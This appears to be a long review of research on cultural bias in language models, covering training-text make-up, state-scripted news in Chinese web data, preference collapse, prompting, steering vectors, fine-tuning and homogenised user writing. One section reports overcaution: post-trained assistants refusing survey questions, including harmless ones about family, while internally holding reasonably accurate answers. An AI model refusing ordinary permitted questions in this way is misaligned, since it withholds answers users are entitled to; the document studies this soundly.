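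Context can still change the answers considerably. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models "You are a philosopher", the models' answers moved towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension. When told "You are a tax accountant", the models moved towards putting human needs ahead of those of other living things. In another test, after six of the models each exchanged 60 messages with a copy of themselves, with no set task, they were more inclined to say that nature is conscious and less inclined to favour mechanistic explanations. However, the short role descriptions barely affected the scores on the 18 statements, so some beliefs seem to change more easily than others.

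These findings are compatible if a prompt that names no worldview still acts as context and reliably brings out the assistant character. The model would then have a stable default and still be able to produce many other ontologies. The contradictions that Köhler and Neuhaus found are good evidence against a single ontology that governs every answer, but not against this possibility, because a model could contradict itself across characters while each character remains consistent.

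Many of ChatGPT's contradictions also involved borderline cases, such as shadows and glaciers, which English speakers might classify either way. Its answers about monkeys and hammers were more consistent. Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern for values, with more consistent answers about Thanksgiving than about euthanasia. A model's default assumptions may therefore be most stable where most of its training text agrees. If so, users would be least likely to notice the most stable assumptions, because most writers share them.

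This evidence for a stable default comes mostly from stated beliefs, which may not match what a model assumes in other tasks. Answers from all eight models in the 2026 survey described people as interdependent, while answers from the four older chatbots defined a human as a biological individual. One model could easily give both answers, since the survey describes interdependent people as "distinct yet fundamentally connected". A stronger test would give the same current models the questionnaire and a set of practical tasks, such as planning a flood defence or counselling a grieving family, and compare their questionnaire answers with the assumptions in their advice.

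## Why do models favour a few cultures when their training text contains many?

Models can describe Ethiopian food, arranged marriage and the legal status of the Whanganui River, so their training text must contain something about each. Yet their default answers reflect a narrow range of cultures. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage, from the collection of text to the last round of post-training. Several could operate at once, but they call for different remedies. Adding text would help models represent a culture that is missing from the data, but would do little if post-training suppresses what they have already learned about it.

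### The make-up of the training text

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Even the Chinese share is large in absolute terms, at 2.6 billion tokens, which is about the size of English Wikipedia in Olmo 3's training mix.

Collections that aim to cover many languages are less lopsided, but still uneven. CulturaX, a public collection of cleaned web pages, has 7.18 billion documents, according to *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026). *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 189.5 million of them are in Chinese. That is 2.6% of the collection, though China has about a sixth of the world's people.

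These shares affect default answers because, as with the invented river passages earlier, a model that knows nothing about the writer has to allow for every kind of writer. If c stands for a kind of writer, then

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c | question) × P(answer | c, question)

where the sum runs over all the kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the passages in English about wedding food mention a tiered cake, and that ten other traditions' dishes get 4% each. A perfectly trained model gives the cake a probability of 60%. A low temperature then exaggerates the majority. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the cake's share rises from 60% to 96% (treating each dish as a single token).

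The same formula explains why the language of a question matters. A question in Amharic makes an Ethiopian writer much more likely, while a question in English could come from many countries. This fits the finding by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues that when a prompt is in English or another language with plenty of text, models lean less towards the countries where that language is official.

But language shares don't explain many of the defaults in earlier sections well, such as why, in English, assistants mention Japan about as often as the United States, or why Chinese models rate moral issues more like Americans than like Chinese people. They also don't measure how much text comes from each culture, since Nigerians and Indians write a great deal in English.

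Sahu and colleagues tried to count cultural content directly by having a language model label 5.6 million items. Just over half came from people's conversations with AI models, and most of the rest from datasets that developers use at different stages of training. Cultural content included everything from local foods and holidays to social norms. The model labelled 65% of the CulturaX sample as cultural, but only 12% of the example conversations for Olmo 3, 18% of a popular set of preference ratings, and 0.8% of a set of worked reasoning problems.

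Much of this drop comes from a change in subject matter, since 42% of the Olmo 3 examples are about mathematics. But the share also drops within the humanities and arts, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in the Olmo 3 examples and 36% in the preference data.

The comparison exaggerates the decline. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from CulturaX but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. People who checked a sample of the labels also often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The near-absence of culture from the reasoning problems is too large for these faults to explain, but it shows only that this stage gives a model little practice in using cultural knowledge, not that the model has lost it.

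### Who controls the text in a language

A language can have a lot of text online that expresses few independent views. In *Nature*, Waight and colleagues traced how the Chinese government's control of the media affects the answers of models that it does not regulate. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long sequences of words with any of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts or 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

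They found 3.1 million such documents, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

The makers of commercial models don't disclose their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX.

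To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they also continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

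Commercial models show the pattern this would produce. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. When a language model did the judging, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language, relative to English.

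The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and Chinese speakers with no ties to the state may also write more favourably about China than English speakers do. The training experiment is stronger evidence because it separates scripted news from other news. Still, text added at the end of pretraining may affect a model more than the same text scattered through trillions of tokens, and nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the scripted news.

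This large effect of language seems to conflict with the study by Haslett and colleagues, in which switching between English and Chinese barely changed models' moral ratings, but the topics differ. Governments dictate news about party congresses far more than opinions about divorce, so media control is a good explanation for some political answers but a poor one for the general lean towards self-expression values.

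Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text in the training data. The Whanganui tradition, by contrast, has very few published texts.

### Do models work in English internally?

A model may also handle every language by converting it into English internally, which would bring English assumptions into even a conversation in Arabic. To test this, researchers have to examine the model's internal state before it produces a word.

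A model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers that each add an adjustment. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the vector has the same length in every layer, researchers can apply this final step after an earlier layer to see which token the vector is closest to producing, a method called the logit lens.

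In 2024, Wendler and colleagues tracked the probabilities of words across the layers of Llama 2. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, and then had to translate *fleur*. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese character for "flower" nor the English word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese character's overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to those of other languages. They did not conclude that the model first translates into English and then into Chinese.

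In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the test from single words to whole sentences. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared most often for nouns and verbs.

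The researchers also tried to steer the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to their internal state. Vectors calculated from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. If the models' concepts were equally close to every language, both kinds of vector should have worked about equally well.

But a model can share concepts between languages without those concepts being English. In 2025, Anthropic found features in Claude that were common to English, French and Chinese. A feature is a recurring pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to something recognisable, such as a concept or a language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this sharing depends on English, using small models trained on mixtures that were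 between 90% and 20% English, and one model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

They scored each feature by its entropy,

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is each language's share of the text sequences that activate the feature. H is zero if only one language activates it and highest if all of them do so equally. In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, even in the model that had seen no English. A shared set of concepts therefore seems to develop whatever the mixture, and heavy training on English may pull those concepts towards English.

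It is unclear how much this contributes to cultural bias. *Fleur* loses nothing important if it passes through "flower", but words such as *mouri*, the life energy in Rāwiri's account, could lose their meaning because English has only rough equivalents. Wendler and colleagues chose words with a one-token English translation, because only those gave a clean test, so their results are little evidence about the words most likely to lose their meaning.

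Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Veto* that models distinguished less between Arabic-speaking countries when prompted in Arabic than in English. When asked in Arabic how people in different countries would answer survey questions, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Inside three models, the researchers found features that responded strongly to Arabic but only weak ones for individual countries. The language of the prompt apparently outweighed the name of the country, so Iraq and Sudan got nearly the same answers.

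### How preference ratings narrow a spread of answers

Training on preference ratings can make answers nearly uniform even when the raters disagree. In the standard method, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward that the ratings imply for an answer, and β sets how strongly training resists changes to the model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose a model offers religious and secular comfort equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the secular answer. The usual way of turning ratings into rewards gives that answer an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model gives the secular answer 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the 40% of people who preferred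 the religious answer almost never see it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this "preference collapse". One remedy it discusses is to train separate reward models for different groups, so that the majority's preference does not decide every answer.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were deliberately different, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. The researchers then gave the models the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge which values the models' free-text answers favoured.

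People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' answers in English nearly all leaned towards both secular and self-expression values, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the lowest score that any model had on each of the two axes and counting the people who scored at least as high on both. Somebody just outside the models' range might still be content with most of their answers, so the figure doesn't mean that 59% of people would dislike them. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

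Ratings cannot easily correct this lean, because the answers that people rate usually come from the models themselves. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a request independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. A rater who wants a traditional answer therefore usually has none to choose. When the researchers instead told a single model to write four answers representing "diverse values", without naming any, 60% of sets included a traditional answer and 53% a survival-oriented one. Training on these sets taught models preferences that they had failed to learn from independently sampled answers.

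This is strong evidence that the models can produce a wider range of answers than they do by default. It helps more to explain how a narrow default persists than how it began. Comparisons of models before and after post-training are more useful for explaining how it began. In some of these, assistants mention Japan more than their base models do, and in others, Llama's answers give a bleaker picture of the world after post-training.

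However, preference training doesn't affect every kind of bias in the same way. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) applied two training methods to ratings from people and from an AI model, then tested how well the trained models predicted different countries' survey answers. In most cases, training either failed to even out the models' accuracy between countries or made it more uneven. Training on people's ratings preserved accuracy more consistently than training on the AI's ratings. Ordinary preference training is therefore not a dependable remedy, but these results don't show that it is the main cause of cultural bias.

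### When a refusal hides an answer

Post-training can also teach a model to refuse questions. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether refusals conceal cultural knowledge by asking 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of these as sensitive because safety training often targets their subjects, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The post-trained assistants refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is.

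Whenever a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had given to the possible survey answers just before it produced the first word of the refusal. They rescaled these to add up to one and calculated the average answer they implied. They scored it as

1 − |model's answer − country's average| / length of the scale

On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, and the models' open answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were closer to the survey in 19 of the 23 models with any post-training. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", because the model seems to have a reasonable answer that its safety training blocks. In further experiments, altering the models' internal states changed whether they refused, which supports the idea that the block is separate from the knowledge.

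A comparison of training stages supports the same conclusion. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after training on example answers, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after the final stage. Over the same stages, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.599 to 0.667.

The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, though, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Models may also refuse questions that happen to be easier to predict, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. When Zahraei and colleagues used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared, although the hidden answers still matched the spread of human answers better in most of the assistants. Safety training also doesn't have to produce this effect, since GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive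 questions and refused them hardly more often than harmless ones.

### How much is absent, and how much is suppressed?

Zahraei and colleagues come closest to counting how often suppression occurs. On 11 of their 29 sensitive questions, models showed suppression, meaning that they often refused but were fairly accurate when they answered. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily and were wrong. Models had little trouble with the remaining nine. These proportions can't apply to cultural bias in general, because the researchers picked the questions that safety training was most likely to affect. Even on these questions, the models answered about three-quarters of the time, and refusals cannot explain bias in the answers that models give.

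Zhang and colleagues write that models do not lack knowledge of different values, but *The Culture Funnel*, by Sahu and colleagues, is subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". For broad values, Zhang and colleagues have the better evidence. A single instruction that named no values quadrupled the share of sets with a traditional answer, which would be impossible if the models had never learned to write one. Most of this bias seems to arise because more common text and post-training make another answer more probable, not because the models lack the less common answer or refuse to give it.

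Sahu and colleagues' view better explains gaps in local knowledge. Older models that confused North Korean life with South Korean life, or gave stereotypes about Ethiopia, were probably trained on too little text about those places. No one has shown that they had learned better answers and failed to give them. Knowledge that Whanganui Iwi have never written down is missing from the training text altogether, so no change to post-training could bring it out.

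## Can a prompt or further training make a model answer from another worldview?

If a model has learned a less common answer but rarely gives it, changing the prompt may be enough to bring it out. If it never learned the answer, someone has to supply it, either in the prompt or through further training. Researchers have tried prompting, further training, and steering the model's internal state. Most measured success with values surveys or questions about cultural facts, so their results bear more on values and knowledge than on ontology.

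### Naming a country or an occupation

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. For each of the 107 countries and territories on their map, Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models that they were an average human being born and living there. This moved the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to local survey results for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the local survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units, and for Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

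For the other 19% to 29% of countries, the prompt made no difference or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Its default answers were already close to Finland's, which left little room for improvement but doesn't explain why naming Finland moved them more than two units further away. The problem also affects countries further from the default, such as Taiwan, where the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

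*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average gain in five models whose weights anyone can download. When the prompt named no country, the models' average distances ranged from 2.2 to 3.2 units. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name cut them to between 1.0 and 2.0. The researchers then had software propose other instructions, test them on some countries and keep the best. On countries left out of this search, the most successful version beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. But the search and the final test used the same ten survey questions, so the tuned prompts may not help with other subjects.

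The way a prompt frames the task also affects how closely a model's answers match people's. Wedgwood and colleagues compared telling a model that the user was from Egypt, telling it to answer as an Egyptian, and asking it to predict how an Egyptian would answer. Prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, the average distance from people's answers was about 0.34 by default, 0.31 when the model played a citizen and 0.27 when it predicted a citizen's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by only about 0.02 with any of the three prompts. Some models apparently contain more information about a country's answers than they use when playing one of its citizens.

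The best prompt closed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because the researchers compared a single answer with a population's spread of answers. Prompts helped most with religion, gender roles and work, and least with trust in institutions and democracy.

A prompt can also include examples of a culture's answers. *Measuring the Machine* reports that Choenni and Shutova (2024) did this with material from the World Values Survey and brought models closer to local values in several languages. This is in-context learning, although the examples may have drawn on what the models had already learned about a country rather than added anything new.

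Many prompts name a job instead of a nationality. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told the same five downloadable models that they were an average person working in one of 234 occupations. Most of the answers stayed on the self-expression side of the map, with a dense cluster around Protestant Europe. Within that region, answers given as auditors and risk analysts were more secular and less focused on self-expression than those given as designers and therapists. Answers for occupations in religion and theology were more traditional.

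The researchers had no survey of real auditors or therapists for comparison, so these differences could be accurate or stereotyped. The occupations' general location is easier to judge, because most of the world's teachers and nurses live outside the West. A model that places the average member of so many occupations near Protestant Europe is probably still relying on its default.

### Writing in the local language

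Asking a question in another language changes a model's answers, but often doesn't bring them closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. When Wedgwood and colleagues translated the questions without naming a country, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved slightly closer to speakers of the language (by 0.012) and the other three models moved slightly further away (by up to 0.034). In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models with survey respondents in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found that skill in a language did not guarantee a match with its speakers' values.

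Language has a clearer effect on some other tasks. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT psychological tests of whether people see themselves as independent or as part of a group, and whether they focus on objects or on relationships. GPT's answers were more group-minded and focused on relationships in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute how robust this result is. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models given the same description of a friend's depression judged it more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. An earlier study had found a similar difference among people.

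Combining a local language with a named country doesn't reliably help either. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that naming China or the United States in the prompt reduced the total distance from the two countries' values by 18.7% in English, but by only 4.9% in Chinese. But Haslett and colleagues found that prompting in a country's language helped models adopt that nationality on the World Values Survey items. A developer who wants local answers can't assume that translation will produce them, and needs to test each model.

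### Steering a model towards what it already knows

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) show in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that a model can have local knowledge but not use it when answering a question in the local language. For example, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

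One study tested models on questions that had one American answer and one local answer, such as which of two names is more common "here". Each question was asked in English with a sentence like "I live in Turkey", and again in the local language without that sentence. Naming the country improved the score by 35 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and by 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter one. Including a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, also closed much of the gap.

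The researchers then tried to get the same improvement without naming a country. They recorded the internal state of the smaller Gemma 2 model on prompts that named the country and on prompts that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average state with the country − average state without it

This difference, v, is a steering vector. A multiple of v was added to the model's state at one layer while the model wrote its answer. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

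| Questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Personal names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering didn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge must already have been in them. A vector calculated only from questions about names also increased the share of local answers about cities, which suggests that the model represents "answer for this place" in a fairly general way. An average of the vectors for other countries increased the share of local answers too. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar gain when every option came from a different culture, which suggests that the averaged vector does more than steer the model away from the American answer.

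The gains were much smaller on the two sets of broader cultural questions than on names and cities. Steering is therefore good evidence that a model has local associations it doesn't use by default. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason from a whole other worldview, because a vector that makes "Sergey" more likely than "George" may not change how the model reasons about a family or a river.

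### Retraining on the people a model matches worst

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used it to correct two models' worst mismatches with human survey answers. They defined 63 personas by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. One persona was an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They asked each model 100 times how important God is in each persona's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with those of real people who fit the persona.

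Their measure was the normalised Wasserstein distance,

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, G(k) is the same share for the model, and the sum runs from k = 1 to 9. If every person answered 10 and the model always answered 5, the distance would be 5/9, or 0.56. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, this measure treats a 9 as a smaller error than a 5 when the right answer is 10.

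For each model, the researchers picked the five personas with the most clearly established mismatch. All five were American for Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and Chinese for Qwen3, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They then trained each model on the most common answers that people of those five types had given to other survey questions, except those about religion. Training used about 1,000 to 1,200 examples and took less than 15 minutes per model.

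Bielik's gains carried over to the question about God. Its distance fell for all five American personas, by an average of 16.8%. Qwen3 got worse on four of its five Chinese personas, and its average distance rose by 13.9%.

Czolgowski and Iyasele credit Bielik's improvement to cultural patterns that transfer between questions, but their results for the other personas suggest that Bielik simply learned to give higher numbers for almost everybody, which helps wherever people are fairly religious. Its distance fell by an average of 10.4% for Slovak personas, whose average answer is close to the American one, but rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese personas, who mostly place little importance on God. The five personas it matched worst after training were all older Chinese people. Bielik also did not improve on average for the American personas left out of training.

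The experiment tested only one question, so a question on another subject might have produced a different pattern. Separate training for each culture might also avoid some of the side effects. In the earlier CultureLLM project, Li and colleagues did this by training a small set of additional weights for each culture on variations of World Values Survey questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the resulting models also improved on other tasks, such as recognising offensive language. This is better evidence that training on survey answers can affect other tasks, though recognising what offends people is very different from sharing their worldview.

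### Models built for a region

Some developers start with local text instead of correcting a finished model. AI Singapore builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, and Tao and colleagues mention similar projects in Sweden and Japan. Such a model may handle local languages better, but it won't necessarily reflect local values.

Bielik is a useful test, because its developers built it for Polish. The World Values Survey's latest wave has no Polish data, so Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovakia as a substitute. Before any retraining, the models' average distances on the question about God were:

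| Personas from | Bielik 11B (Polish model) | Gemma 3 12B (American model) | Qwen3 4B (Chinese model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home population or the nearest substitute. Bielik beat Gemma by more on Slovak personas (0.057) than on Chinese (0.026) or American ones (0.005), which could be a modest benefit of regional training. But Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, so the comparison depends partly on how close each country's answers are to 7.

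Results for other regional models are also mixed. AceGPT still refused a question about national pride after extra training on Arabic text, and Japanese models did poorly on the adversarial bias test written in Japan. Many developers build a regional model by continuing to train an existing one, so the new model often inherits much from the older one.

The content of training text may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on Japanese moral judgments written in English did better than one trained on Western judgments written in Japanese. Collecting more text in a language will therefore help less if much of it is translated or repeats foreign material.

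### Writing as people did in the past

Historical writing offers a stricter test than a survey, because researchers can compare a model's prose with what people wrote at the time. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drew 866 questions, each with a specific context, from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how important Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians with introducing Western education. One wrong answer, taken from an 1882 British colonial report, credits Macaulay.

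For the hardest writing tasks, a judging model repeatedly compared each answer with the genuine passage and several inferior ones. The researchers set the scale so that a second genuine passage would average 90. They also trained a separate program to estimate the date of the prose. The table compares several modern models with Talkie-1930, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. The version shown was trained further to follow instructions.

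| Model | Writing in context | Filling gaps in texts | Knowledge and inference | Style fits the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 85.7 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| Talkie-1930 13B | 32.9 | 6.3 | 22.6 | 87.7 |

The best modern models wrote far better answers than Talkie, even though they were trained on enormous amounts of later text. They also used the context. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

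Talkie did better when the researchers tested whether a model gave genuine answers a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones, rather than asking it to write new text. On the writing questions, the base version of Talkie gave the genuine answer a higher probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text. So a modern model can produce one convincing answer even though its probabilities still favour modern prose.

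Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training text. Talkie has only 13 billion parameters and often had trouble following the instructions, so its low writing scores may reflect its general weakness more than the limits of old text.

The modern models were better at judging period writing than at producing it. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and asked the models that wrote them to choose between each answer and the genuine passage. The reasoning models picked the genuine passage 71% to 84% of the time.

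Writing as if from the past also requires a model to leave out what it knows about later events. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told models to ignore everything after a certain date. On questions where later events affected the answer only indirectly, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the earlier date 50.5% of the time. Telling it to think step by step reduced this to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the forbidden facts. Having it first restate the cutoff date and recall what people knew by then raised the figure to 66.4%. A model playing a member of another culture could make the same kind of mistake by returning to its usual assumptions when a problem doesn't mention the culture directly.

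### Is a prompted worldview a caricature?

Critics argue that a model told to answer as an Egyptian or a Victorian gives an outsider's caricature of that person. Some of the evidence above supports them. Country prompts work best on religion and gender roles, where national stereotypes are strongest. In *Chronologic*, even the best models overused "thee" and "thou" when writing characters in nineteenth-century novels, and made some of the women exaggeratedly pious.

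*Shachi* (2025) describes an early way to measure caricature, which Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed in 2023. The method first checks whether a persona's answers can be told apart from the model's default ones, then measures how much they exaggerate features associated with the persona. For example, a simulated Egyptian who brings up the pyramids when asked about tax would score high on both measures.

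Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure exaggeration across countries instead. For each survey question, they average the countries' answer distributions and calculate how far each country diverges from that average. They do this for people and for simulated respondents, then divide:

preservation = divergence between simulated countries / divergence between real countries

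A result of 100% means that the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. A higher figure means the model has exaggerated the differences, and a lower one means it has flattened them.

In tests of four models on two questionnaires, prompts that named only a country exaggerated the differences between countries to between 184% and 501% of their real size. Detailed personas, with invented personalities, beliefs and habits, shrank them to between 14% and 59%. Yet the detailed personas usually scored best when the researchers compared the model's answers for each country with that country's survey results. A developer who looked only at those scores would usually choose the method that erased most of the differences between countries.

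The high figures probably overstate the caricature, because the measure ignores the order of the options and counts 7 and 8 as being as different as 1 and 10. If every simulated Kenyan answers 8 and every simulated Indian answers 7, the two countries have no answers in common, even though real Kenyans' and Indians' answers overlap a great deal. A lack of variety within each simulated country, which is a different distortion from stereotyping, can therefore look like exaggerated differences between countries. The low figures for detailed personas may also come from the personas' design, since the researchers drew the invented traits from the same list for every country.

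Veselovsky and colleagues found evidence of both faults in short stories. Naming the country made a model's stories more alike, and another language model rated them as more stereotyped. Steering preserved more variety, and the second model rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture. The researchers did not ask people from those cultures whether they agreed with the ratings.

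Defenders of prompting can reply that the default answer is also a distortion. Tao and colleagues present cultural prompting as an easy improvement that anyone can use, not a complete fix. With it, GPT-4o's answers for Jordan were only 0.36 units from the survey's position, so prompts don't always overshoot. For a Jordanian user, an imperfect approximation may be more useful than default answers that resemble Finland's. This is a good reason to use prompts to reduce average error, but it doesn't justify treating the output as a Jordanian's testimony.

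Another reply is that caricature is a fault of current models and may fade. Scores for writing in context rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026, although nobody seems to have been training models for that task. Underwood and colleagues suggest that models could improve further by criticising their own drafts, since they can often explain what makes an answer sound like pastiche. However, the models showed this skill when they had a genuine passage to compare with their own. A model writing from a tradition with few published texts, such as that of the Whanganui River, would have little to compare its draft with, and only people from the tradition could say whether the draft was a caricature.

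## Do these models narrow what their users write and think?

A prompt can change a model's answers, but users who don't write one get the default. The worry is that if many people rely on a few models for drafts, ideas and explanations, they may start to write, and perhaps think, in those models' default framings. Framings that are already rare would decline most, because the models would seldom suggest them. This worry is similar to what Haghighi and colleagues call "ontological harm". It is a claim about people, so testing models alone can't establish it.

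It also matters whether the claim is about individuals or groups. *The convergence paradox* points out that homogenisation is a property of a collection of texts, not of a mind. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), people with access to a model's ideas wrote better stories, but their stories were more alike.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

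The most direct test of cultural convergence in text comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned people to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever the writer paused. The model's instructions didn't mention any culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

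To measure convergence, the researchers used software that turns each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, using

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.48 for essays written without suggestions and 0.54 for essays written with them. Essays also became more alike within each country.

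This measure doesn't show who moved towards whom, so the researchers also compared aided writers in one country with unaided writers in the other. Suggestions brought Indians' essays closer to Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays closer to Indians' by 0.12.

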